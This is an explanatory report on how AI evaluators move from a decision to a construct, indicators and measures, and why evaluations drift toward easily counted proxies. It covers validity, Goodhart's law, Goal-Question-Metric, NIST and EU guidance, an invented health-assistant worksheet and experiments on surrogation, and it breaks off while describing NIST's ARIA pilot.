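# How AI evaluators choose what to measure, and why evaluations drift toward what is easy to count

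## Goals, constructs, indicators and measures

An AI evaluation is a systematic attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence system can do, how it tends to behave, or what happens when people use it. Evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually produce a number, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, its rank among competitors, or the rate at which it refuses dangerous requests. A common form is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. People then use the number to answer broader questions than how well a model does on the tasks, such as whether to release or buy it. The vocabulary for drawing these broader conclusions comes mostly from psychology and education, where researchers have tried for more than a century to measure things nobody can observe directly, including intelligence.

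Capability evaluations measure what a system can and cannot do in areas such as mathematics, law or deception. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), developers and regulators use them to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and prospective adopters use them to judge whether it could take over particular tasks. Safety evaluations test whether a system could cause harm or help someone else cause it. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of what a model produces, such as whether it can give a correct laboratory protocol, from tests of what people achieve with it. A model can give a correct protocol without helping an attacker any more than a search engine would. Capability and safety evaluations differ more in purpose than in method. For example, a virology quiz measures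 knowledge, but evaluators worried about bioweapons use it to assess safety.

Developers test their own models and publish the scores in their release announcements. Government institutes test models too, often before release, and so do independent groups such as universities, non-profit laboratories and commercial auditors. Government testing has so far depended largely on the developers' consent. By May 2026 all five leading American developers had agreed to give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that a month later White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing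 its assessments, at least for a time. In September, Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarised reports that Britain's AI Security Institute may not get to test the two companies' new models. Outside auditors may fill some of the gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced on December 3, 2026 that six companies would each hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. For now, a buyer or a journalist often has to judge a model from the scores its developer chose to publish.

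Benchmarks inform release criteria, procurement guidelines and public policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, names them among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier legal duties. Yet *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks are poorly suited to predicting how a system will perform in real use.

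### From a question to a number

The *goal* of an evaluation is the decision or question it is meant to inform. Whether a new model is "good at software work" depends on what someone plans to do with it. A software company might be deciding whether to let the model repair reported bugs in its products, with one engineer checking each change. A school choosing a tool to teach beginners to program would have a different goal and would need a different evaluation of the same model.

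The company then has to name the ability its decision depends on. Software work includes design, writing new features, reading other people's code and finding out what customers want. The relevant ability here might be finding the cause of a reported fault in a large, unfamiliar codebase and repairing it in a way its maintainers would accept. This ability is the *construct*, which is the capability, tendency or risk that evaluators want to measure but cannot observe directly. They can only watch particular repairs and infer the ability from them.

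An *indicator* is something observable that evaluators take as evidence about the construct. Possible indicators here include whether the fault disappears, whether everything else still works, whether a maintainer accepts the change, how many minutes the maintainer spends checking it, and whether the same fault returns within six months. They require very different amounts of time and labor. A computer can check whether the fault has gone in seconds or minutes, a maintainer's verdict may take an hour of a skilled person's time, and confirming that the fault has not returned takes the full six months.

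A *measure* is the rule that turns an indicator into a number, including the tasks, the conditions and the scoring. The company might collect 200 old bug reports, restore the code to its state before each repair, and give the model one attempt of up to an hour per report. It would then run the project's automated tests and record the share of reports for which every test passes. If every test passes for 120 reports, the score is 60%. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, works similarly. Allowing three attempts, or giving partial credit for a half-working repair, would produce a different number for the same model.

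The company wanted to know what its maintainers would accept, but it measured what passed its automated tests. The test-pass rate is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what evaluators want to know because it is easier to obtain. Some proxies save money, and others are unavoidable. As CSET points out, nobody evaluates biological risk by carrying out an attack, so evaluators measure intermediate things, such as whether access to a model shortens the time people need to plan one.

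Other papers divide these steps slightly differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) calls the construct a "phenomenon" and splits the measure into a "task" and a "metric". In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. *Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025), which argues for borrowing measurement theory from the social sciences, sets out more steps to take before a test exists. Its example is measuring text that demeans social groups. Evaluators start with everything people might mean by "demeaning", choose the groups and a definition, and then list specific linguistic patterns they can count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. After that, they decide whether sociolinguists, crowdworkers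 or members of those groups should count them. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad word to the test, which makes it hard to say what the test measures.

### Validity and reliability

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct its users say it captures. Evaluators can't measure it directly, because there is no true score for bug-fixing ability to compare with the 60%, so they have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence.

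One kind is coverage, or content validity, which means that the tasks include all the important parts of the construct. If the 200 bug reports all concern crashes, the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles security holes or slow pages. Weidinger and colleagues give a subtler example: monitoring after release might reveal that a model's code runs correctly but that users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Tests of function would miss this problem, so evaluators would have to add tests of legibility. Such gaps can extend across a whole field. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% the reliability of performance, while no questions concerned self-replication or evading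 human oversight. The analysis included only public benchmarks, so private testing may cover some of what is missing.

Criterion validity, or agreement with an outside criterion, is usually harder to establish. The software company could let several models repair real bugs for three months and see whether the higher-scoring models have more of their changes accepted. This is probably the most persuasive evidence for a buyer, but it is slow to collect and requires using the models on real work before anyone knows how good they are. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that fewer than a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

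Evaluators can also compare measures with one another. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that a sound measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent evidence) and agree less with measures of different things (discriminant evidence). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure, and checked how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. Safety benchmarks that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often agreed only weakly with each other.

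BBQ is a test of social bias, but a model's score may also depend on how well it reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, rankings by BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so readers who take a high score as a sign of fairness may largely be seeing how well the model reasons.

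Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this method has limits. Weak agreement between two tests does not show which is flawed, and few if any of the benchmarks had been checked for validity themselves. "Bias" may also refer to several different things, in which case good tests of it should disagree. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. But the comparison can also support a benchmark. Tests of over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, separated cleanly from tests of refusal, as their designers had intended.

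Validity is a property of the claim drawn from a test as well as of the test itself. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test. Similarly, a score of 60% may support the claim that the model can repair similar faults in similar code, but not the claim that it can maintain the company's products. The related term external validity refers to whether results from test conditions hold in the outside world. A measure can lack external validity even if it captures its construct well in the laboratory.

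*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and a measure can be reliable without being valid. Caban cites a benchmark for agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Such an agent will score 38% every time it is tested on the same tasks, but the score is not evidence of skill at booking flights. Agreement among graders doesn't establish validity either, since graders who all look at the same distorted material can agree about it completely.

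An unreliable measure can support only weak claims. With 200 tasks and a score of 60%, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A fresh sample of similar bug reports could easily have given 55% or 65%, so the company would be unwise to prefer this model to a rival that scored 57%. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

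A measure that was sound at the start can also become less reliable as people use it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from Donald Campbell, is about institutions. It holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's example was the school achievement test, which becomes less informative about pupils once the aim of teaching is to raise scores.

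### Three meanings of drift

Writers on measurement use the word "drift" for different problems. An instrument drifts when its readings change although what it measures has not. Early thermometers disagreed with one another until their makers found a dependable liquid. Simulated customers, which are language models that play the user in tests of service agents, can also disagree. Caban reports that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. If a testing firm replaced its simulator, its scores could move by that much with no change in the agents.

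Sometimes what people need to measure changes while the test stays the same. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) calls this "construct drift" and argues that it affects English tests for university admission. These tests examine what applicants can do unaided, while students increasingly read, draft and revise with AI tools. The scores still give some indication of a student's command of English, but less of their readiness for academic work as students now do it. Gui presents no new data, so how much the tests now differ from that work is an open question. Tests of bug-fixing could drift in the same way if engineers came to spend their days checking repairs that models had written.

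Measurement drift here means that evaluators gradually replace measures close to the goal with measures that are easier to count. This can happen even when the instrument and the ability being measured stay the same. Automated grading can contribute by creating "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. At the software company, this drift might take three years. In the first year, maintainers read all 200 repairs and say which they would accept. In the second, they are busy and read 40. In the third, the company reports only the test-pass rate, under the old heading. Every figure it has published is accurate, but it no longer knows whether its maintainers would accept the model's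 work.

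## Writing down the purpose before choosing a measure

The software company ended up reporting a test-pass rate under an old heading. If it had written down at the start what that rate stood in for, a new manager could have seen that the maintainers' verdict was missing. Methods for keeping such a record go back decades, and government bodies have recently begun to publish their own for AI. The procedure has six steps: naming the decision and who makes it, saying which result would change it, defining the construct, deriving questions from the construct, choosing indicators, and only then choosing measures.

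### From the decision to the measure

The people who run an evaluation are often not the ones who act on it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a "decision-maker's dilemma" in which agency heads, editors, compliance officers and others outside the technical team must decide whether to deploy a system without solid evidence of how it behaves in the places they oversee. Naming the decision-maker helps because different people need different evidence about the same model. At the software company, the head of engineering needs to know which repairs the maintainers will accept, and the finance director how many paid hours the model saves.

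The next step is to say which result would change the decision. Suppose a maintainer takes two hours to repair a typical bug by hand and half an hour to check a repair by the model. If the maintainer accepts a share *p* of the model's repairs and redoes the rest, the average bug takes 0.5 + 2(1 − *p*) hours, so the model saves time if *p* is above 0.25. (The threshold would be higher if maintainers sometimes missed a bad repair.) If passing the tests is a fair guide to acceptance, a score of 60% is precise enough for this decision, though not for choosing between models with similar scores. If no plausible score would change the decision, the company can skip the test.

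The next step is to define the construct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to write a precise definition, list what it leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately. For example, repairing a bug involves both finding the fault and fixing it, and a single score can't distinguish a model that finds faults but fixes them badly from one that fixes faults well but struggles to find them. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, starts from what stakeholders expect of a system in a particular place and turns their claims into constructs. One team specifies this context and another runs the tests, so the definition doesn't depend only on what the testers know how to measure.

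Evaluators can break the construct into questions that someone could answer, such as whether a repair removes the fault, whether it breaks anything else, and whether a maintainer would accept it unchanged. Some questions will be impractical to answer. They should stay in the record with a blank beside them so that readers can see what the evaluation leaves open.

Indicators and measures come last because an evaluator who starts with a ready-made test can end up defining the ability as whatever that test measures. Evaluators can legitimately choose a measure because it is cheaper, but they should record what it replaces. For a similar reason, the Network asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading.

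### Goal-Question-Metric

Software engineers have a well-known version of this procedure called Goal-Question-Metric (GQM). According to *GQM+Strategies* (Basili, Heidrich and colleagues, 2007), it came out of work on flight software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Many software companies now use it to decide what data to collect about their products and processes.

*A Goal Question Metric Approach for Evaluating Security* (Kassou and Kjiri, 2013) describes the approach's three levels. At the conceptual level, people state a goal for some object, such as a product or a process. At the operational level, they write questions whose answers would show whether they had met the goal. At the quantitative level, they attach metrics to each question to answer it with data. They plan from the goal down to the metrics, then interpret the results in the reverse order. This lets them leave out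 metrics that answer none of the questions and notice questions that still lack a metric. In this report's terms, a metric is a measure, and the questions connect the construct to its indicators.

Good questions are hard to write from a vague goal, so GQM provides a five-part template. The table shows Basili and colleagues' example next to a version for the software company.

| Part of the goal | Example from Basili and colleagues | The software company |
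|---|---|---|
| Object | The system test process | The model's repairs to reported bugs |
| Purpose | Evaluation | Deciding whether the model may make such repairs |
| Focus | Defect slippage (faults that testing fails to catch) | Whether the repairs are acceptable |
| Viewpoint | The corporation | The maintainers |
| Context | Organization X | The company's own code, with one engineer checking each change |

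Changing one part of the purpose can change which measures are needed. From a customer's viewpoint, whether the fault returns matters more than whether the code is easy to read. If no engineer checked the changes, the company would need to know how much damage the worst repairs do, and an acceptance rate would no longer be enough. The focus is the easiest part to fill in badly. Writing "quality" or "safety" there doesn't define what is to be measured, so the questions have to define it.

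GQM also calls for an interpretation model, which is a statement of how to read the data. The software company might write in advance that a high test-pass rate and a low acceptance rate together mean that its tests miss something the maintainers care about. Without such a statement, managers can cite whichever rate supports the opinion they already hold of the AI model.

Basili and colleagues developed GQM+Strategies to connect these goals to the wider aims of the organization, which the original method does not do. For example, a company that wants fewer customer complaints could build a more reliable product or find more faults through testing. If it chooses testing, the test team's goal becomes reducing the defects that customers report, and the team writes a GQM plan for that goal. The company records its assumptions at each level, along with any goals that compete with this one. If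 defects fall but complaints don't, it can go back and check whether customers were complaining about defects.

A related method, Goal-Argument-Metric, replaces GQM's questions with claims. Kassou and Kjiri explain that its users state what they want to be able to assert, then work out what data would demonstrate it. This may suit release decisions better, since a developer usually has to defend a claim such as "this model does not make attacks easier". GQM can cover such cases too. However, GQM's popularity is not evidence that writing goals down changes what people measure.

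### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI evaluation now recommends a similar order, with the purpose defined before the measure is chosen, although the documents differ in where they start. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for technical staff who test language models and agents with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft's final practice, on reporting qualified claims, returns to the purpose by asking evaluators to limit their conclusions.

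The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so an evaluator who follows it has already decided to use one and only has to choose which. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective and says they may be most useful when time, expertise or money is short. The head of engineering, who wants to know what maintainers will accept, might need a different kind of evidence.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of Princeton researchers argue that the draft, which concentrates on capability, should list reliability as a separate objective. They use "reliability" in the engineering sense of how dependable an agent is, not how repeatable a measurement is. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails on the same tasks, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but this won't work if the other fails on different tasks each time. A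 single accuracy score per agent doesn't show this difference, so the researchers recommend running every task several times, and they used five runs in their own study.

Their proposal also shows why evaluators need to state how people will use the system. The researchers argue that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that dependability had improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. They call their findings preliminary, and the set of benchmarks was small. If the pattern holds, a buyer who writes down only "capability" as the objective could switch to a more accurate model without gaining any dependability, which matters most for unsupervised work.

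The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators who mostly use existing tests. It has three steps: establish why the evaluation is being done, define the construct, and consider whether the evaluation measures it. Its example of hiring software shows how the purpose can determine the measure. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and a program picks 30 people, including 18 of the strong ones. Its recall, the share of strong applicants it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its picks who are strong, is only 60%. An employer who fears missing good people would be pleased with this program, while one who has time for only a few interviews might prefer a program that picks 12 people, 11 of them strong, even though its recall is 55%.

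The Network then tells evaluators to survey the available benchmarks and write down what they expect each one to measure and how that relates to their objective. They should read some of the test items if they can, and record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts some later outcome. A benchmark that is only conceptually related needs further support, such as a threat model (an account of how someone could cause harm) or the judgement of subject experts. Evaluators should also check whether the test is too easy or too hard to separate the models, whether it has enough varied items, and whether the models may have seen the answers in training. A human baseline helps them interpret the results, because a score of 10% could be poor or impressive depending on how well people do.

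The purpose also affects how evaluators run the test. For a customer service tool, the Network recommends prompts and tasks that resemble real use. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, evaluators may instead adjust the prompts over several runs to reduce refusals or misunderstandings, recording each change. A misuse assessment would usually need this upper limit, since a determined attacker will also try more than once.

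The guide does not cover how to interpret the results or how to build a new test, which evaluators must do when the survey turns up nothing suitable. Its examples of a purpose are also fairly general, such as comparing the capabilities of different models. An evaluator would still have to specify who will act on the comparison and how large a difference between models would matter to them.

NIST's other draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), introduces a method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and the full name plays on "decathlon". Assessors put a system through a set of Events, using Tools, and collect data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts they want to measure. The framework has no standard list of tests. NIST's outline for a proposed international standard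 on testing AI similarly leaves out specific methods because they are changing too quickly.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organization states its objectives in the first stage, takes no measurements until the third, and works out what the results mean for its decision in the last. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, worries that companies will turn even this framework into a checklist and aim to show that a system has "passed TEVV". He suggests that managers ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test. A manager with no technical training could ask all four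 questions, and an evaluator who kept a written record could answer most of them from it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets standards for the quality of evidence. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes. Internal validity means that a result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in the method, such as a bug in the scoring program. Reproducibility means that others can obtain the same result. These demanding requirements don't replace a statement of purpose, because a careful, repeatable test of how politely a model answers could meet all three and still be irrelevant to whether the model helps people make weapons.

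Of these documents, the EU Code and the Network's guide are complete. Britain's AI Security Institute announced the guide's completion on July 23, 2026, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Both NIST documents still appear to be drafts. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31 and those on TEVV-Athlon on October 6, and NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page listed no final version of either in early December. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.) On November 24, NIST released a draft on another kind of evidence, measurements of uplift, or how much a system improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for comment until February 22.

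### A worksheet for a health assistant

The following worksheet and all its weights, costs and scores are invented. A regional health service wants to put an AI assistant on its website to answer the public's health questions. The medical director must decide whether a nurse needs to read each answer first. If the results are not good enough, the assistant will only draft answers for nurses.

The construct is the assistant's ability to leave a person with a safe and correct idea of what to do next about a health concern. It excludes diagnosing conditions and changing prescriptions, which the service will not allow. In GQM terms, the object is the assistant's conversations with the public, the purpose is to decide whether to launch it, the focus is the safety of people's next steps, the viewpoint is that of the person asking, and the context is a public website with no nurse involved.

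| Indicator and weight | Question | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers, 35% | Does the assistant recognize when someone needs urgent care? | Share of 200 dangerous cases, written by emergency doctors in everyday language, in which it sends the person to urgent care; two doctors read each answer | $20,000 |
| Proper referral, 25% | Does it recommend the right level of care, and no higher? | Share of 300 anonymized helpline cases in which its advice matches what three clinicians agreed beforehand | $9,000 |
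| Users' understanding, 20% | Do people know what to do afterwards? | Share of 240 members of the public, each acting out one case with the assistant, who then name the right next step | $24,000 |
| Factual accuracy, 15% | Is its health information correct? | Share of 1,000 multiple-choice questions it answers correctly, scored by a program | $200 |
| Declining disallowed requests, 5% | Does it refuse what the service forbids, such as help with forging a prescription? | Share of 500 forbidden requests it declines, as classified by another model | $100 |

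A higher score is better in every row, so the score for missed dangers is the share of dangers the assistant catches. Most of the money pays for people's time. Writing the 200 dangerous cases takes half an hour each, and two doctors spend five minutes each on every answer. Together, this takes about 133 hours at $150 an hour. The two automatic measures together cost $300 of the $53,300 budget, less than 1%, and carry 20% of the weight. If the service had started with what it could test in an afternoon, it would probably have kept only those two measures.

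The measures are still proxies. People acting out a case are calmer than people with chest pain, and multiple-choice questions don't test whether the assistant explains things correctly in its own words. Some measures also have to be checked against the others, because an assistant that refused every request would score 100% on the last row but do badly on referral and understanding.

The director writes down the reasons for the weights before any testing. Missed dangers come first because a person who should be in hospital may stay at home, and the harm can be permanent. Poor referral delays care or fills emergency departments with people who don't need them, but someone can often correct the mistake later. Understanding matters because correct advice doesn't help a person who misreads it. Factual accuracy gets less weight than a reader might expect because many harmful errors already lower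 the earlier scores, and a larger weight would count the same harm twice. Disallowed requests come last because they should be rare on this site, and the service has other safeguards against forged prescriptions.

The weights also determine how much a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. If missed dangers count for 35% of the total and declining requests for 5%, a one-percentage-point gain in the missed-dangers score offsets a seven-point loss in the declining-requests score. The director can ask doctors and patients about this trade and change the weights if they find it absurd. But a weighted total can still hide a serious weakness, as the scores of two imaginary assistants show.

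| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 80 | 98 |
| Proper referral | 90 | 82 |
| Users' understanding | 90 | 78 |
| Factual accuracy | 98 | 85 |
| Declining disallowed requests | 100 | 88 |
| **Total with the weights above** | **88.2** | **87.6** |
| **Total with 5 points of weight moved from accuracy to missed dangers** | **87.3** | **88.2** |

Assistant A wins under the original weights even though it overlooks 40 of the 200 dangerous cases, while B overlooks four. The director therefore sets a minimum that an assistant must meet whatever its total score: it must catch more than 95% of dangerous cases, the rate that the service's telephone nurses achieved in an earlier audit. To be 95% confident that an assistant's true rate on cases like these is above that level, the director can accept at most four misses in 200. Only B qualifies, with no misses to spare. The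 director then uses the weights only to compare assistants that have met the minimum.

A small change in the weights reverses the order of the totals, so people should be able to dispute the weights before anyone has seen the scores. Emergency departments might ask for more weight on referral, since they receive the patients the assistant sends unnecessarily. Patient groups and people who read little English might want more weight on understanding, and the service's lawyers might want more on disallowed requests. The company selling the assistant may point out errors in the test cases but has no say in the weights, because it has a stake in the result. The service publishes the worksheet for a month, and the director answers each objection in writing and then sets the final weights. If someone wants to change them after the tests, the service reports the totals under both the old and new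 weights.

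## Whether stating goals changes what gets measured

The health service's director wrote down a purpose before choosing measures, and spent most of the budget on people's time. But the director might have chosen the same measures without a worksheet. Careful evaluators probably tend both to write down their goals and to pick good measures, so finding the two together doesn't show that writing down goals improves the measures. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest evidence comes from a review of published benchmarks, experiments on how managers treat performance measures, and a US government pilot that linked its questions to a construct only after testing.

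### How often benchmark papers define their subject

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 specialists then checked those by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

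For each paper, a specialist answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed. Reviewers coded 46 randomly chosen papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate, so the percentages are approximate, especially for questions that required judgement.

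Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. The reviewers classed 47.8% of these definitions as contested, as with "harmlessness", which researchers understand in different ways. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore gave a widely accepted definition. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare results, and just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. At least 24.8% of the papers therefore defined what they were measuring without offering such evidence.

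Convenient measures were common too. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, while only 13.0% used any human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model performs with larger numbers. A benchmark could have this problem even if its paper defined mathematical reasoning precisely.

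These figures show how common the omissions are, but not that stating a goal prevents them. Even if papers with clear definitions had better tasks, that might be because their authors had more time or experience. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and it ends in 2024, so current practice may be better or worse.

### Experiments on managers

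A clear goal can lose its influence once people have a number to aim at. Management researchers call this *surrogation*, treating a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. For example, a manager whose job is to please customers may start to care only about the survey score and pester customers for top marks. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019) draws on the work of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick to list three conditions for surrogation: the goal is fairly abstract, the measure is concrete and conspicuous, and the person accepts the substitution, perhaps without noticing. AI evaluations often meet the first two conditions because they use concrete scores, such as 87%, to measure abstract qualities such as "reasoning ability".

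Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. Surrogation was more common among people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than among people whose pay depended on several. Harris and Tayler suggest this may be because several measures remind people that none of them captures the whole strategy.

The same researchers then tested whether involving managers in setting the strategy reduces surrogation, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Participants who chose the strategy surrogated less. The researchers were surprised that deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have this effect. This is probably the most relevant result for written goals, because reading or discussing a statement of purpose is closer to deliberating than to choosing. If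 the result carries over, giving a testing contractor a statement of purpose might do little to prevent surrogation, while letting the contractor help decide the purpose might do more.

In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant, which was responsible for making the water safe, and to cut its costs. They chose among nine treatments, all within the acceptable range for water quality, on a scale where higher numbers meant more savings and lower quality. Half of the participants received a fixed payment worth $5, and the other half a bonus equal to 20% of the savings, in an experimental currency. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

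Every participant had read that the plant's job was to provide safe water, so stating the purpose did not cancel the effect of the bonus. Akinyele also varied what participants read about the city council. Half read that it was rigid and wanted the largest savings within the quality limits, regardless of warnings from the consultant who had proposed the treatments. The others read that it wanted savings but would also consider the consultant's warnings. The average choices were 6.03 and 5.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Its main result also has a simpler explanation than surrogation. Participants who earned more by choosing cheaper treatments may have known what they were giving up and taken the money.

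Pay cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Surrogation*, a seminar abstract, reports that having a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. It also reports support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the real objective in mind. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. Writing down a goal might therefore help by making people stop and think, although neither experiment tested this.

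Evidence from real companies is less controlled. The American bank Wells Fargo said it aimed to build long-term relationships with customers, and it tracked progress by counting how many products each customer held. The stated aim didn't prevent employees from opening 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler blame the measurement itself for the fraud, while a former regulator they quote blames the bonuses.

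Harris and Tayler's more hopeful example is Intermountain Healthcare, a group of American hospitals and clinics that wanted to reduce unnecessary treatment for lower back pain, which usually goes away within weeks. It tracked how often doctors waited at least four weeks before recommending a scan or anything more invasive. Practicing doctors helped set the strategy, nobody's pay depended on the number, and the target was 80% because some patients need treatment at once. They think these choices made surrogation much less likely. But the case only illustrates the idea, because Tayler had advised Intermountain and the article gives no figures from a comparable group that left its doctors out.

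### How far this applies to AI evaluators

The managers in these experiments were given measures and decided how to act on them, whereas AI evaluators choose the measures. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what happens once a benchmark exists than about how people choose one. The managers' closest counterparts in AI are the development team that has to raise a model's score and the executive who reads the score each month.

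Evaluators face some similar pressures. A developer may win customers with a high score, and a concrete number is easier to discuss than an abstract ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns researchers that they may be tempted to measure speed or the amount of text produced when they want to know whether people have become more skilled. This is methodological advice and doesn't show how often researchers do this.

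The advice to use several measures may also need a qualification, since they help most when they miss different things. The software company could report three automatic tests of the same repairs and still learn nothing about what its maintainers would accept.

It is also hard to know whether professional evaluators would be more or less likely than Akinyele's online workers, who made one decision about an imaginary city, to treat a measure as if it were the goal. Expertise should make the gaps in a measure easier to see, but someone who has spent two years building a benchmark has reasons to believe in it.

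None of these experiments compared people who followed a procedure such as Goal-Question-Metric with people who did not. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving 60 evaluators the same request, such as the software company's, the same budget and the same priced list of 20 possible measures. Half the evaluators, chosen at random, would write down the decision, the construct and the questions before seeing the list. Maintainers who didn't know which group an evaluator belonged to would judge how useful they would find each plan. The researchers could also compare how much of the budget each group spent on automatic tests.

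### The ARIA pilot

NIST's program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests applications with people as well as with preset questions. In its pilot, described in NIST (2025), evaluators settled the general purpose early but left the link between questions and construct until later. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues with AI applications, and the report gives example scores for a travel planner, a television guide and a meal planner.

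The pilot used three kinds of testing. For the meal planner, *model testing* consisted of eight preset prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests that mentioned a nut allergy and celiac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application fail, for instance by getting it to recommend an ingredient the user couldn't eat. In *field testing*, people used it to plan a meal around their own restrictions or preferences and then filled in a questionnaire.

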